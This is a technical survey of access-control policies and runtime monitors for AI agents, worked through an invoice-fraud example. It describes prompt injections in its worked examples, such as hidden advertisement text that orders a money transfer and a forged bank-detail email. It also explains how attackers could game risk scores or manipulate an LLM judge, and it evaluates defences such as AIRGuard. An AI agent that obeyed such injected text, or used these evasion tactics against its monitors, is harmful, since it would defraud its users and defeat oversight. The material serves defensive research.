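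A monitor can block the channels it can't observe. Tether does this for shared memory, which programs can use to exchange data without the usual requests to the operating system. Sistla and colleagues also tested a stricter policy that blocks background processes and database connections. That policy could keep the payment agent from reaching the supplier register if the register is in a database.

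Another solution is to reduce the number of channels. Palumbo and colleagues did this with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that uses one memory for its conversations with different people, so something its owner said in private could come up in a conversation with the owner's manager. They split the assistant into four agents with separate memories and let them communicate only through one monitored tool.

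The payment for the March invoice is fairly easy to intercept, because the company can make `pay` the agent's only way to move money. Recording everything that led to the payment is harder. For example, the fraudster could phone the employee, who would then type account 9082 into the request. The record would correctly list the user as the source, and the second `confirmed` rule would let the payment through.

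Missing events are especially dangerous in a policy that allows whatever it doesn't deny. If the record leaves out the link between the email and `message_3`, the engine can't derive a denial and the fraud goes ahead. The company could instead refuse every payment unless a rule allows it:

```
allow(A) :- confirmed(A).
```

A missing link to the email then makes no difference. If the register rule is the only rule for `confirmed`, the check is the same as in Cedar and needs no history. If the company also accepts a manager's approval as confirmation, the monitor needs a reliable record of approvals, which is much easier to keep than a record of everything that influenced the agent.

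## The case for graded trust and risk scores

Most of the rules so far rest on yes-or-no facts, such as whether an email is untrusted or whether the register confirms an account. Supporters of graded trust object that this wastes information. A message from Acme's usual address is less reliable than the supplier register but much more reliable than text in a web advertisement. Actions also vary in how much harm a mistake can do. A wrong calendar entry takes a few minutes to fix, while a wrong payment can cost thousands of euros. A policy that took account of these differences could require better evidence for more dangerous actions.

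*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how applying a cutoff to each message separately can lose information. An agent wants to send text to an outside service, and the policy forbids this if any message the text is based on refers to a certain company. A classifier puts the probability at 45% for one message and 25% for another, so a monitor that applies a 50% cutoff to each message clears both. But the probability that at least one of them refers to the company is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. At either figure, a monitor that combined the probabilities before applying the same cutoff would block the agent from sending the text.

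Risk scores entered access control long before AI agents. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, wanted organizations to share sensitive information quickly without giving everyone near-blanket access. They defined the risk of a request as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage. Their system allows a request below a "soft boundary" and refuses one above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows the request but takes precautions, such as extra auditing or counting the excess risk against the user's risk budget. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a concept paper on sharing classified information, adds operational need, which can outweigh the risk when, for example, troops under fire need a document that might leak. Cheng and colleagues admit that their probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about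 the future and that it is better to make the guess explicit.

### The safety margin ratio

In the second version of their survey, Shi and colleagues replace the first version's verdicts of High and Low with a number. They call it the safety margin ratio, after the safety factors that engineers use:

```
ratio = (belief trust × intent trust) / risk

belief trust = provenance × confidence × consistency
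intent trust = tool trust × safety of the tool's output
risk         = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)
```

The provenance score is highest for the developer's instructions and the authenticated user, and lowest for unverified third parties. Confidence measures how certain the model is, and is typically calculated from the probabilities it assigns to its output. Consistency falls if the model reaches contradictory beliefs when it works through the same question several times. The risk score is the largest of three scores, which rate how secret the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how much else the action could affect.

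The agent acts alone if the ratio of trust to risk reaches an upper threshold. The system refuses if the ratio is below a lower threshold, and asks the user to confirm if it falls in between. Shi and colleagues suggest 1.0 as the lower threshold, so that the system refuses whenever risk exceeds trust.

They apply the ratio to a user who opens a web page containing a malicious advertisement. The image contains text too faint or small for a person to notice, which tells the agent to transfer 100 to account 8821. The agent reads the screen and takes the text for a request from the user. Shi and colleagues give web content a provenance score of 0.1 and the text recognition a confidence of 0.9. They set intent trust at 0.3, because the transfer has nothing to do with the user's browsing and the user never confirmed it aloud. A transfer has the maximum risk of 1.0:

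```
belief trust = 0.9 × 0.1          = 0.09
ratio        = (0.09 × 0.3) / 1.0 = 0.027
```

This is far below the threshold of 1.5 used here. Under the paper's rule the system should refuse, but in the worked example it shows a warning and asks the user whether to proceed.

A bigger problem is that no transfer could ever pass. Every trust factor is at most 1, so their product is too, and dividing it by a risk of 1.0 gives a ratio of at most 1.0. Even a transfer that the user had personally dictated and confirmed aloud would have fallen short of the required 1.5.

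Their other case has the same problem. It concerns a phone agent that a user asked to grab tickets in a flash sale. The agent tapped the screen every 50 milliseconds, and the app's defences against bots froze the user's account. Belief trust is 1.0, because the request came from the user, but the robotic tapping brings another factor down to 0.2:

```
ratio = (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.2
```

The threshold is 1.2, and the highest possible ratio at this risk is 1.11. Shi and colleagues suggest adding random delays so that the tapping looks human. But even if this raised the 0.2 to a perfect 1, the ratio would only reach 1.0, and the system would still not let the agent continue alone.

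| Case | Risk | Threshold | Ratio in the survey | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web advertisement | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.027 | 1.00 |
| Ticket sale | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.11 |

Both actions would miss the threshold at any level of trust, so neither example shows that the ratio can distinguish good grounds from bad ones. A simple rule against autonomous payments would give the same results.

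Lower thresholds would fix this. With a threshold of 0.5, a transfer requested by the user could score 0.9 and pass, while the one requested by the advertisement would still fail. But then passing the threshold would no longer mean that trust exceeds risk. That interpretation was already doubtful, because trust and risk have no common unit. An engineer's safety factor, by contrast, compares the load a beam can bear with the load it will carry, which are both forces.

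The ratio can also rank actions strangely. If trust is the probability that the agent's grounds are sound and risk is the damage if they aren't, an action with trust 1.0 and risk 0.5 has the same ratio, 2, as one with trust 0.5 and risk 0.25. Cheng and colleagues' definition gives an expected damage of zero for the first and 0.125 for the second, which is more sensible.

The ratio doesn't help much with the March invoice either. Belief trust describes the agent's whole context, which in both cases contains the register entry and an outside email. The tool and the risk are also the same. Only confidence and consistency could differ, and the fraudster's sentence about account 9082 is clear, so it may not lower confidence. A separate score for the source of each argument would distinguish the two cases better.

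### A language model as the judge

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) addresses tasks that nobody wrote a policy for. The agent submits its goal to a second language model, the judge, which also receives a list of tools with a risk score for each. The judge writes a policy that specifies which operations the agent may perform with which tools. It also reports its uncertainty about the policy and the risk of the task, which the paper suggests setting to the highest score of any tool involved.

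```
if risk > risk threshold or uncertainty > uncertainty threshold:
    ask a human security officer
else:
    grant the permissions for this task
```

They give two worked examples, with a risk threshold of 8.0 out of 10 and an uncertainty threshold of 0.6. In the first, an agent asks to isolate a compromised database, which involves changing a firewall. The risk is 9.5 and the uncertainty 0.75, so a human reviews the request. In the second, an agent asks to count the day's sales leads and post the total to a chat channel. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty 0.10, so the system approves the request automatically.

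These cases are illustrations, and Fleming and colleagues report no experiment. The risk score alone would have led to the same decision in both cases, so they don't show what the uncertainty estimate adds. A more informative test would use low-risk tools on a task the judge misinterprets, to see whether the judge detects its error.

The `or` in the rule is an advantage over the ratio, because high confidence can't compensate for high risk. But the judge decides before the agent reads anything, and its policy covers tools and operations, not arguments. "Pay the March invoice from Acme" is a routine request, so the judge's confidence would probably be high. If `pay` scores above 8.0, every payment goes to a human; otherwise, the agent may pay either account.

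The judge is also a language model, which an attacker might manipulate. Fleming and colleagues point out that a malicious agent could word its goal to get excessive permissions, and leave defences against this to future work.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

Solko-Breslin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, take a more rigorous approach. They add probabilities to Datalog rules over an agent's history and calculate how likely a proposed action is to break the policy. A monitor refuses the action if that probability is too high.

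In one example, an agent uses a redaction tool to remove sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data and file B a 20% chance. The tool fails 10% of the time. The combined file is sensitive if file B is, or if file A is and the redaction failed.

Most earlier methods assume that these events are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead look for the worst case consistent with the three probabilities:

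```
                                   independent                   worst case
A still sensitive after redaction  0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09              min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1
combined file sensitive            0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272    0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3
```

In the worst case, the tool fails only on files that are sensitive, and the two ways of leaking data never happen together, so the total risk is the sum of their probabilities. A monitor that blocks transfers at 30% risk would stop this one if it used the worst-case figure, but would allow it if it assumed independence.

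The exact worst case is slow to compute because the number of combinations doubles with every additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, so the approximation may block a harmless action, but it can't allow one whose worst-case risk is over the limit.

They tested the approximation on recorded runs of agents working at the command line, adding a step to the end of each run that shared the final output. The table shows the results for a limit of 50%:

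| Method | Risky actions blocked | Blocked actions that were risky |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case approximation | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 70.2% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no cutoff for each fact | 70.2% | 100% |

The approximation took 221 milliseconds on average, compared with about a second for Praline. On a set of tasks from cryptographic software, however, it was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

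The perfect score was expected, because the proof guarantees that the fast approximation catches every case in which the exact worst-case calculation exceeds the limit. "Risky" here means exceeding that limit, not leaking data. The test shows that the approximation agrees closely with the slower exact calculation. It can't show whether either would predict real leaks, because the probabilities that files were sensitive or that redaction failed were random numbers.

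The method also works poorly on long tasks. As an agent combines more files, the worst-case probability can reach 100% even if every starting probability is small. The monitor then refuses everything, much as it does when one untrusted email taints an agent's whole context.

### Named levels and a middle outcome

A graded policy doesn't need decimals. Costantini and Pitoni (2026), in *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making*, use five levels of trust, from very low to very high. L-DINF is a logic for reasoning about what agents believe, intend and are able to do. In the extended version, one party rates an agent's trustworthiness, and a possibly different party sets two thresholds for each action:

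```
allow      if trust ≥ autonomy threshold
delegate   if blocking threshold < trust < autonomy threshold
block      if trust ≤ blocking threshold
```

As long as the blocking threshold is lower than the autonomy threshold, exactly one outcome applies. In their example, a junior security analyst with medium trust wants to disconnect a compromised computer. The blocking threshold is low and the autonomy threshold is very high, so the analyst must delegate the job to a senior colleague. If the organization raised the blocking threshold to medium, the analyst's request would fail outright. Because the ratings and thresholds are explicit, anyone can see the reason for each outcome.

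Costantini and Pitoni rate agents, not information, and leave trust in information to future work. But the same three-way rule would suit the source of an account number. With the thresholds from their example, a company might choose these ratings:

| Source of the account number | Trust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier register | Very high | Pay |
| Email from Acme's usual address | Medium | Ask a person |
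| Email from a stranger | Very low | Refuse |

Ranking sources by trust handles a real change of bank better than two labels do. If Acme writes from its usual address about a new account, an employee can phone to check, and nobody has to spend time on an email from a stranger. The company only has to put the sources in order, without deciding whether Acme's address deserves 0.5 or 0.6.

### Calibration

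Systems that use numerical scores need them to be calibrated, so that statements rated 80% likely, for example, turn out to be true about 80% of the time.

This is feasible for a tool such as a redactor. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest running it on files where the right answer is known and calculating an upper limit on its failure rate. If it made no mistakes on 100 files, the 95% upper limit would be about 3%. The limit applies only if the test files resemble the ones the agent will encounter.

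It is much harder to estimate how often a stranger's email about bank details is true. A company could count past cases, but fraudsters choose what to send and will send more of whatever gets through. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot affect how often tools fail. That is reasonable if a detector sees only trusted material or resists manipulation, but checking this is outside the scope of their paper. This assumption is the one most likely to fail for an agent that reads outside email.

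### Offsetting one factor with another

When several factors contribute to a score, an attacker can try to make up for a weak one by improving the others. The fraudster can't easily change where an email came from, but can write it so clearly that the model reads it the same way every time. Take a badly scanned invoice from a real supplier and a neat forgery from a stranger, with invented scores:

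| Email | Provenance | Confidence | Consistency | Belief trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real but badly scanned | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Forged but neat | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The forgery scores higher despite its worse source. Multiplication limits the damage, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor. If the stranger's provenance score were 0.1, belief trust could not exceed 0.1, however polished the forgery was. An average would not impose this limit. The first version's rule was stricter, because a belief had to pass the provenance test whatever its other merits. Shi and colleagues recognize the danger and call for confidence measures that attackers cannot fake.

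Attackers can also manipulate the risk score. If it depends on the amount, a fraudster might ask for ten payments of 420 euros instead of one of 4,200. Under Cheng and colleagues' risk budget, only requests above the soft boundary draw on the budget, so ten small payments might use none of it. The scheme also relies on rewarding people who use their budget well, which would have to mean the employee responsible for the agent, since the agent has no salary or career.

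### Dependence between sources

Two sources that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they could have been wrong independently. Suppose the company estimates a 30% chance that any one email about new bank details is false. The agent finds two such emails from different addresses, both giving account 9082. If they are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and a monitor with a 10% limit would allow the payment. But if the same person wrote both, the chance is still 30%.

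The worst-case method handles this correctly by assuming that the two emails may be either both reliable or both unreliable. But it doesn't count real corroboration unless someone specifies which sources are independent. Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested a case where all the input files' chances of being sensitive rose and fell together. At a 20% limit, only 61% of the actions blocked by the independence method were risky, compared with 98% of those blocked by their own method.

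Cheng and colleagues simplify their calculations by sorting risk factors into groups and treating the groups as independent. Shi and colleagues multiply confidence by consistency, although both scores come from the same model and are likely to be wrong at the same time when a false statement is easy to believe.

### Where graded evidence helps

Scores are most useful where the company can measure their errors and attackers have little influence over them, as with a redaction tool running on internal files. They can also help decide which requests a person should see first. A poorly calibrated score does less harm there, since a mistake changes the order of the queue rather than sending money.

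The company can check the account number in the March invoice against its register, and a risk score would only make that check less certain. A score would be more useful for the amount, which only the 10,000-euro limit has constrained so far. If Acme usually bills between 4,000 and 4,500 euros, the monitor could let an invoice for 4,200 through and ask a person about one for 9,400. If the score missed an overpayment, the company could probably recover it, because the money would still have gone to Acme.

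## What a policy language must be able to express

An attribute check, a trust label and a Datalog rule can each stop the fraudulent payment, so the March invoice alone doesn't show which kind of policy language an agent needs. But the company may want other rules for its payment agent, and some of them require a much more expressive language. The table lists seven rules, each with the simplest mechanism that can express it.

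| Rule for the payment agent | Least machinery that suffices |
|---|---|
| Pay at most 10,000 euros at a time. | A comparison on one request |
| Pay nobody after opening an outside email. | One label for everything the agent has read |
| Take the amount from an outside email if necessary, but never the account number. | A label for each argument |
| Apply the same rule if the account number has passed through notes, summaries and files. | Recursion, or a label that software updates at every step |
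| Accept a new account number if two independent sources give it. | A record of who stated what and which sources are independent |
| Believe an invoice about how much the company owes, but not about where to send the money. | A list of sources and subjects, plus recursion if sources can delegate |
| Pay only if a manager approved the payment in the past week, has not withdrawn the approval, and the bank details have not changed since. | A record of events with their times, and a way to express "not since" |

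The second, third and fourth rules require increasingly detailed information about where the agent's data came from. The other four rules have separate requirements, so a system that can trace an account number through a thousand steps might still be unable to express an expiry date.

RBAC fails at the first rule, because a role permits payments of any size. ABAC handles it easily. The second rule needs only one piece of memory. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), draws a similar rule, which forbids a program to send messages after reading a file, as a machine with two states. For the payment agent, the machine would be:

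```
CLEAN:    pay                  → allow, stay CLEAN
          open outside email   → allow, go to TAINTED
TAINTED:  pay                  → refuse
          anything else        → allow, stay TAINTED
```

This is the low-watermark rule with two labels, so it also blocks the legitimate payment. The third rule avoids that by treating the amount and the account number separately.

### Dependence through any number of steps

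Suppose the agent copies the fraudster's account number into a note, summarizes the note in a report and later takes the number from the report. A policy could search the record of dependencies for chains of a fixed length:

```
one step:     depends_on(payment, email)
two steps:    there is an x such that
              depends_on(payment, x) and depends_on(x, email)
three steps:  there are x and y such that
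              depends_on(payment, x) and depends_on(x, y) and depends_on(y, email)
```

None of the three formulas covers a longer chain. Joining the formulas for every possible length with "or" would solve this, but there are infinitely many lengths and a formula has to be finite.

The transitive closure of `depends_on` is the relation between items connected by a chain of `depends_on` links of any length. First-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers such as "there is an x", can't define it. *Relational Queries Computable in Polynomial Time* credits Aho and Ullman with pointing this out for a standard database query language in 1979. The textbook chapter *Datalog* gives transitive closure as the most conspicuous example of a simple operation that language can't express.

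For example, suppose two payments each depend on a different email through a very long chain of notes, and the two chains are not connected. In a record that contains only dependencies, a first-order formula of a given size can test only the items within a certain distance of the payment and email it is applied to. If the chains are long enough, that range covers only a few notes around the first payment and a few around either email, and these surroundings are the same whichever email is tested. The formula therefore gives the same result for both emails, although the first payment depends on only one of them. A larger formula can cover a greater distance, but it fails in the same way when the chains are longer still.

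Aho and Ullman proposed adding an operator for recursion, and the recursive rule in the company's Datalog policy does the same job. ABAC rules have no recursion, but they can still enforce the restriction if other software computes a label while the agent works. When the agent creates a note, this software combines the labels of the note's direct inputs. It doesn't have to look further back, because those labels already reflect the inputs' histories. Even after a thousand steps, the policy only has to check whether the account number's label is "trusted".

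So ABAC can't express the rule over a raw record of dependencies, but it can test a result that another program has calculated. The company must then trust that program to handle the part of the rule that ABAC can't express. If the program gives every saved note a fresh label, the fraudster's number becomes trusted as soon as the agent saves it in a note.

A Datalog policy also relies on software to record each direct dependency accurately, but the rule for following the chain is in the policy, where an administrator can read it and more easily change it. For example, the company could add one condition to accept account numbers influenced by Acme but by no other outsider. A two-value label can't support this rule because it doesn't show which outsider lowered it.

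### Agreement between independent sources

When Acme changes banks, a company that pays Acme might accept the new account number if an email from Acme and a phone call to Acme both confirm it. Trust labels handle this badly because the join of the two sources' labels keeps the worse one, so a second source can lower trust but not raise it.

One might instead keep the best label when either source would be enough by itself. Lattices have an operation for this, the meet (⊓), and T ⊓ U = T. But it doesn't help with two untrusted sources:

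```
U ⊔ U = U     (worst of the two)
U ⊓ U = U     (best of the two)
```

Corroboration requires two weak sources to count for more together than either does alone. Adding more levels of trust to a lattice won't make this possible, because combining a label with itself in any lattice returns the same label.

Labels that list sources have a different problem. If the agent adds up the sums in two emails, the total depends on both. If both emails give the same account number, the agent could have got it from either. The list of sources is the same in both cases. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, describes a finer record called why-provenance, which stores every minimal set of facts that would be enough to reach a conclusion:

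```
total of two invoices:           {email_1, email_2}
account number in both emails:   {email_1}  or  {email_2}
```

A policy could then require two sets that share no source. Spera uses these records to trace which combinations of capabilities let agents reach a forbidden state, but the same kind of record would work for evidence.

Two emails are still not independent if the fraudster wrote both. In Datalog, the company could make independence an explicit condition:

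```
confirmed(A) :- pays(A, Supplier, Account),
                states(S1, Supplier, Account), states(S2, Supplier, Account),
                independent(S1, S2).
```

If the engine assumed that two sources were independent whenever the record showed no link between them, the fraudster would need only two email addresses to pose as both. It is safer to list the pairs of sources that the company accepts, such as Acme's usual email address and a call to the phone number in the register. *Distributed-Knowledge Authorization Language* (Gurevich and Neeman, 2008) mentions older policy languages, such as Delegation Logic and SecPAL, that can require agreement from a certain number of parties. But counting parties doesn't establish that they are independent.

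A label system can account for corroboration through endorsement, using a separate program that compares the sources and raises the label if they agree. As with ABAC, this leaves the difficult part of the rule outside the policy.

Other systems deliberately rule out any gain from agreement. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines the restrictions on agents that call one another, so that each call can only narrow the permitted tools, memory and budget. This is sensible for authority, because two agents without permission to pay shouldn't gain it by agreeing with each other. It would be wrong for evidence about a bank account, where agreement can be a good reason to trust the evidence more.

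### Trust limited to one subject

*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) argues that trust in a source usually covers particular subjects, not everything it might report. In the paper's example, a patient has good reason to believe a doctor about a throat infection, but not about whether a diamond is real. The paper also gives a method for accepting only part of a report.

The method starts with all the situations that might be true and groups together those that the source has no authority to tell apart. Suppose the company trusts invoice emails on amounts but not on account numbers. Two situations with the same amount and different accounts then belong to the same group. When a report arrives, the method widens it to cover every situation in the matching group. It then changes the existing beliefs as little as possible to fit the widened report:

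```
existing belief:     account …4417
report in email:     account …9082, amount 4200
widened report:      any account,   amount 4200
resulting belief:    account …4417, amount 4200
```

The fraudulent email and the honest invoice lead to the same belief, and the money goes to Acme. Hunter describes an ideal reasoner. A language model may not follow this procedure, but a monitor could apply the same grouping to recorded statements.

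The basic method fails when two sources disagree on a subject where the company trusts both. If the register gives account 4417 and the user types another number, no situation fits both reports. Hunter therefore adds degrees of trust, so that the more trusted report prevails.

Lists are enough when the sources and the subjects they are trusted on are fixed. For example, a Cedar policy can check the account number's sources against one list and the amount's sources against another. Lists become awkward when sources can appoint other sources. Suppose the treasury department is responsible for suppliers' bank details and asks a verification desk to confirm changes by phone. Someone would have to add the desk to the policy, then edit the policy again if the desk appointed someone else. Researchers developed authorization logics for this kind of delegation long before language models could call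 tools.

### Authorization logics

An authorization logic separates what someone states from what the system accepts. The formula `Acme says p` doesn't imply p. To conclude p, the system needs another rule, usually about whom it trusts.

In *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic*, Hirsch and Clarkson (2013) credit Lampson and colleagues with the two basic operators, `says` and `speaksfor`. If Ana speaks for the finance department, the department says everything Ana says.

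Hirsch and Clarkson define `says` by giving each party a set of statements called its worldview. `Acme says p` holds if p is in Acme's worldview. Earlier definitions used possible worlds, and a party said p if p was true in every world it considered possible. Hirsch and Clarkson prefer sets of statements because real systems usually start from things like signed messages and reason from there. Their notion of belief is close to the one used in belief-aware authorization.

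A worldview must contain every logical consequence of its statements, which affects how the company should divide up its sources. If the company treated the whole mailbox as one party, that party's worldview could contain contradictory statements about Acme's only account, one from the honest invoice and one from the forgery. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the worldview would then contain every statement. The company can avoid this by treating each sender or message as a separate party.

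`speaksfor` covers every subject, which is far too broad for the verification desk. Nexus Authorization Logic (NAL), which its designers used for reasoning about access in an operating system, adds a restricted form of delegation. DKAL, the language that Gurevich and Neeman first described in 2007, has an operator for trust on a particular statement. They write it `tdOn`, short for "is trusted on". Two of DKAL's rules are:

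```
C1:  a knows x                    if a knows (p said x) and a knows (p tdOn x)
C2:  a knows (p tdOn (q tdOn x))  if a knows (p tdOn x) and a knows (q exists)
```

C1 lets a party accept a statement from someone it trusts on that statement. C2 lets a trusted party pass the trust on.

Gurevich and Neeman illustrate the rules with an employee who buys the right to download an article. The same derivation works for a genuine change of bank. Suppose Acme moves to an account ending in 5520, and the verification desk confirms this by phone. The monitor starts with three facts:

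```
1.  Monitor knows  Desk said (Acme's account is 5520)
2.  Monitor knows  Treasury tdOn (Acme's account is 5520)
3.  Monitor knows  Treasury said (Desk tdOn (Acme's account is 5520))
```

Line 2 is an instance of the company's policy that it trusts the treasury on suppliers' accounts. Line 3 records the desk's appointment. The monitor also knows that the desk exists, because line 1 mentions it. It can now derive:

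```
4.  Monitor knows  Treasury tdOn (Desk tdOn (Acme's account is 5520))   C2, from 2
5.  Monitor knows  Desk tdOn (Acme's account is 5520)                   C1, from 3 and 4
6.  Monitor knows  Acme's account is 5520                               C1, from 1 and 5
```

The monitor can derive only one thing from the fraudster's email, that the email said Acme's account is 9082. No rule trusts the email on bank accounts, so C1 doesn't apply. The fraudster could add a claim that the treasury has approved the email as a source, but that would be another statement by the email, and the monitor would have no basis for accepting it either. The desk's authority is also limited. If the desk reported a different amount for the invoice, the monitor couldn't use C1 to accept it.

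Delegation in DKAL can pass through any number of parties, and the system can still answer queries in polynomial time. If the company doesn't want the desk to appoint anyone else, it can use a second operator, `tdOn0`, which gives trust without the right to delegate.

*A Logic for Authorization Provenance* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2010; a different Hu from the NIST guide's) offers another way to control delegation, by recording whose statements a decision rests on. In one example, the four board members of a building are supposed to decide when a door may open. Each delegates to the next, and the last delegates to Emma, who isn't on the board. Under an ordinary authorization logic, Emma's word would be enough to open the door. If the rule requires the decision to rest only on board members' statements, the door stays shut, because permission can't be derived without Emma's statement. The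 company could similarly require that only the treasury and the desk contributed to a new account number.

The monitor can check that the derivation for account 5520 gives sufficient grounds for the payment without trusting whoever assembled them. If a planner omitted the desk's appointment, the monitor couldn't derive line 5 and would refuse the payment. The justifications in R1 to R3 lack this safeguard, because a planner could omit the fraudster's email from its list of beliefs and the list would still look complete. However, the derivation doesn't show the monitor why the agent proposed the payment.

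The logic's own rules can also contain mistakes. Hirsch and Clarkson found a formula that isn't valid under their semantics but can be derived with NAL's proof rules. They argue that NAL needs correcting for distributed systems whose parts have no agreed common state. They used Coq, a program for checking proofs, to verify that their own logic is sound, but that logic leaves out NAL's restricted delegation.

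### Order, expiry and withdrawal

A correct account number can go out of date, and a manager can withdraw an approval. Datalog with arithmetic can express the last of the company's seven rules, with times in days:

```
overtaken(A, T) :- withdrawal(A, T2), T2 > T.
overtaken(A, T) :- pays(A, Supplier, Account), details_changed(Supplier, T2), T2 > T.

approved(A) :- approval(A, T), now(N), N - T <= 7, not overtaken(A, T).
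```

The last rule needs `not` because, without negation, new facts can only add conclusions, so recording a withdrawal couldn't cancel an approval. Hirsch and Clarkson's semantics has this limitation, because worldviews may only grow as the system learns more. To handle a withdrawal, a system using such a logic would have to delete the manager's statement and derive its conclusions again, or make approvals expire quickly and ask the manager to renew them.

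An ordinary trust label contains no dates. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can check an expiry date by comparing two attributes, but other software has to find out whether anything has changed since the approval.

Basin et al. (2012) distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The monitor can't stop a week from passing or staff from editing the register. It can still enforce the approval rule, because it can refuse the payment afterwards. It couldn't enforce a rule requiring staff to update the register within a week of hearing about a change.

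### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

Monitors can't enforce some rules, even if a policy language can express them. Schneider showed that a monitor that works by halting a run before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. Its decision can depend only on the steps of the current run so far. Later steps can't make a bad step acceptable, and every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps.

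"Never pay an account outside the register" is a safety property, but "Pay Acme eventually" isn't, because the agent could still pay later, however long it delays. A monitor that can suppress or insert actions, as well as halt the run, can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, but it still checks only one run at a time.

This is a problem for any rule that the email must have no influence. The standard formal definition of no influence is non-interference. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, state it for secrets: for every run of a system, there must be another run without any secret inputs in which people without clearance observe the same things. To apply it to payments, one can replace the secret inputs with outside emails:

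```
for every run t of the system, there is a run t′ of the system such that
    t′ contains no outside emails, and
    the payments in t′ are the same as those in t
```

The definition applies to the whole set of possible runs, and Clarkson and Schneider call such conditions hyperproperties. To see why a single run isn't enough, imagine two agents that both read the register and the email. One always pays the account in the register, and the other always pays the account in the email:

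| Agent | Honest invoice | Changed bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the register | Pays 4417 | Pays 4417 |
| Uses the email | Pays 4417 | Pays 9082 |

The two runs look identical with the honest invoice. A monitor that sees only one run can't tell whether the email determined the account, because that depends on what the agent would have done with a different email.

Schneider notes that monitors can prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter safety property that rules it out. A ban on payments after the agent opens an outside email comes close to such a property. The email then can't choose the account, but opening it still affects whether a payment goes through, and the ban blocks the honest payment too. Full non-interference would be too strict for the company, because the amount has to come from the email. The company only wants the email not to influence the account number.

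The trace rule behind R1 to R3 is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. But the rule is weaker than non-interference, because it restricts the citations recorded for a plan and not what influenced the plan. Theorem 1 connects citations to influence only by assuming that the citations are complete.

### Influence without authority

A monitor that can't establish what influenced an action can instead check whether anyone with authority permitted it. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to protect agents. Outside content may inform the agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize an action with outside effects. *AIRGuard* distinguishes authority from evidence because an argument may be well supported by evidence even when the action goes beyond what the user wanted.

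AIRGuard represents authority as a record with six parts. For the March invoice, the record might contain:

```
issuer:     the user
subject:    agent_7
scope:      Acme, account …4417
lifetime:   until the task ends
allowed:    read, pay
default:    ask the user
```

A web page or tool result can never be the issuer. The authority for a single step may be narrower than the authority for the task, but not wider. If an action falls outside the record, AIRGuard can, for example, ask the user, run the action in a sandbox or block it. It also estimates the risk of sensitive actions. This estimate can make the decision stricter but can't authorize an action outside the scope.

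A payment to account 9082 would be outside this scope. But the user only wrote "Pay the March invoice from Acme", so something has to add the account number to the scope. If the scope contained only Acme's name, it might cover the fraudulent payment too. AIRGuard would therefore still need a rule giving the register, but not the mailbox, authority over account numbers. DKAL can express this kind of limited trust. AIRGuard also records only the resource that most directly caused each action, but the payment draws on the request, the register and the email.

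Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two sets of tasks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many of which use add-on skills and helper files, and 50 harmless tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as finance and law. They compared AIRGuard with ARGUS, which checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decisions, and MELON, which looks for injections by comparing the agent's actions with those in a masked re-run. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless tasks the agent completed.

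| Test and model | No defence | ARGUS | MELON | AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 / 94.0 | 4.0 / 52.0 | 5.0 / 42.0 | 6.0 / 76.0 |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27.0 / 90.0 | 4.0 / 60.0 | 6.0 / 50.0 | 3.0 / 78.0 |
| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3 / 88.0 | 5.5 / 88.0 | 25.3 / 92.0 | 5.5 / 84.0 |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7 / 94.0 | 25.3 / 91.7 | 26.4 / 94.0 | 9.9 / 94.0 |

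On DTAP-150, AIRGuard's main advantage was that agents completed more harmless tasks than under the other defences, although still far fewer than without a defence. With Haiku, it let slightly more attacks through than ARGUS or MELON. On AgentTrap with Sonnet, ARGUS stopped as many attacks as AIRGuard, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. So checking authority didn't always work better than checking evidence.

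When Qin and colleagues only put AIRGuard's policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt, attack success on DTAP-150 fell from 22% to 17%. When AIRGuard enforced the policy outside the model, attack success fell to 4%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 86% to 75%.

In the AgentTrap tests with two GPT models, 17 attacks got past AIRGuard, and in 11 of them it did not classify the decisive action as dangerous. Some of its successes may have come from broad refusals. In one case, it blocked the agent from reading a list of vendors, which disrupted an attack meant to produce a misleading ranking of them.

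### Comparing the languages

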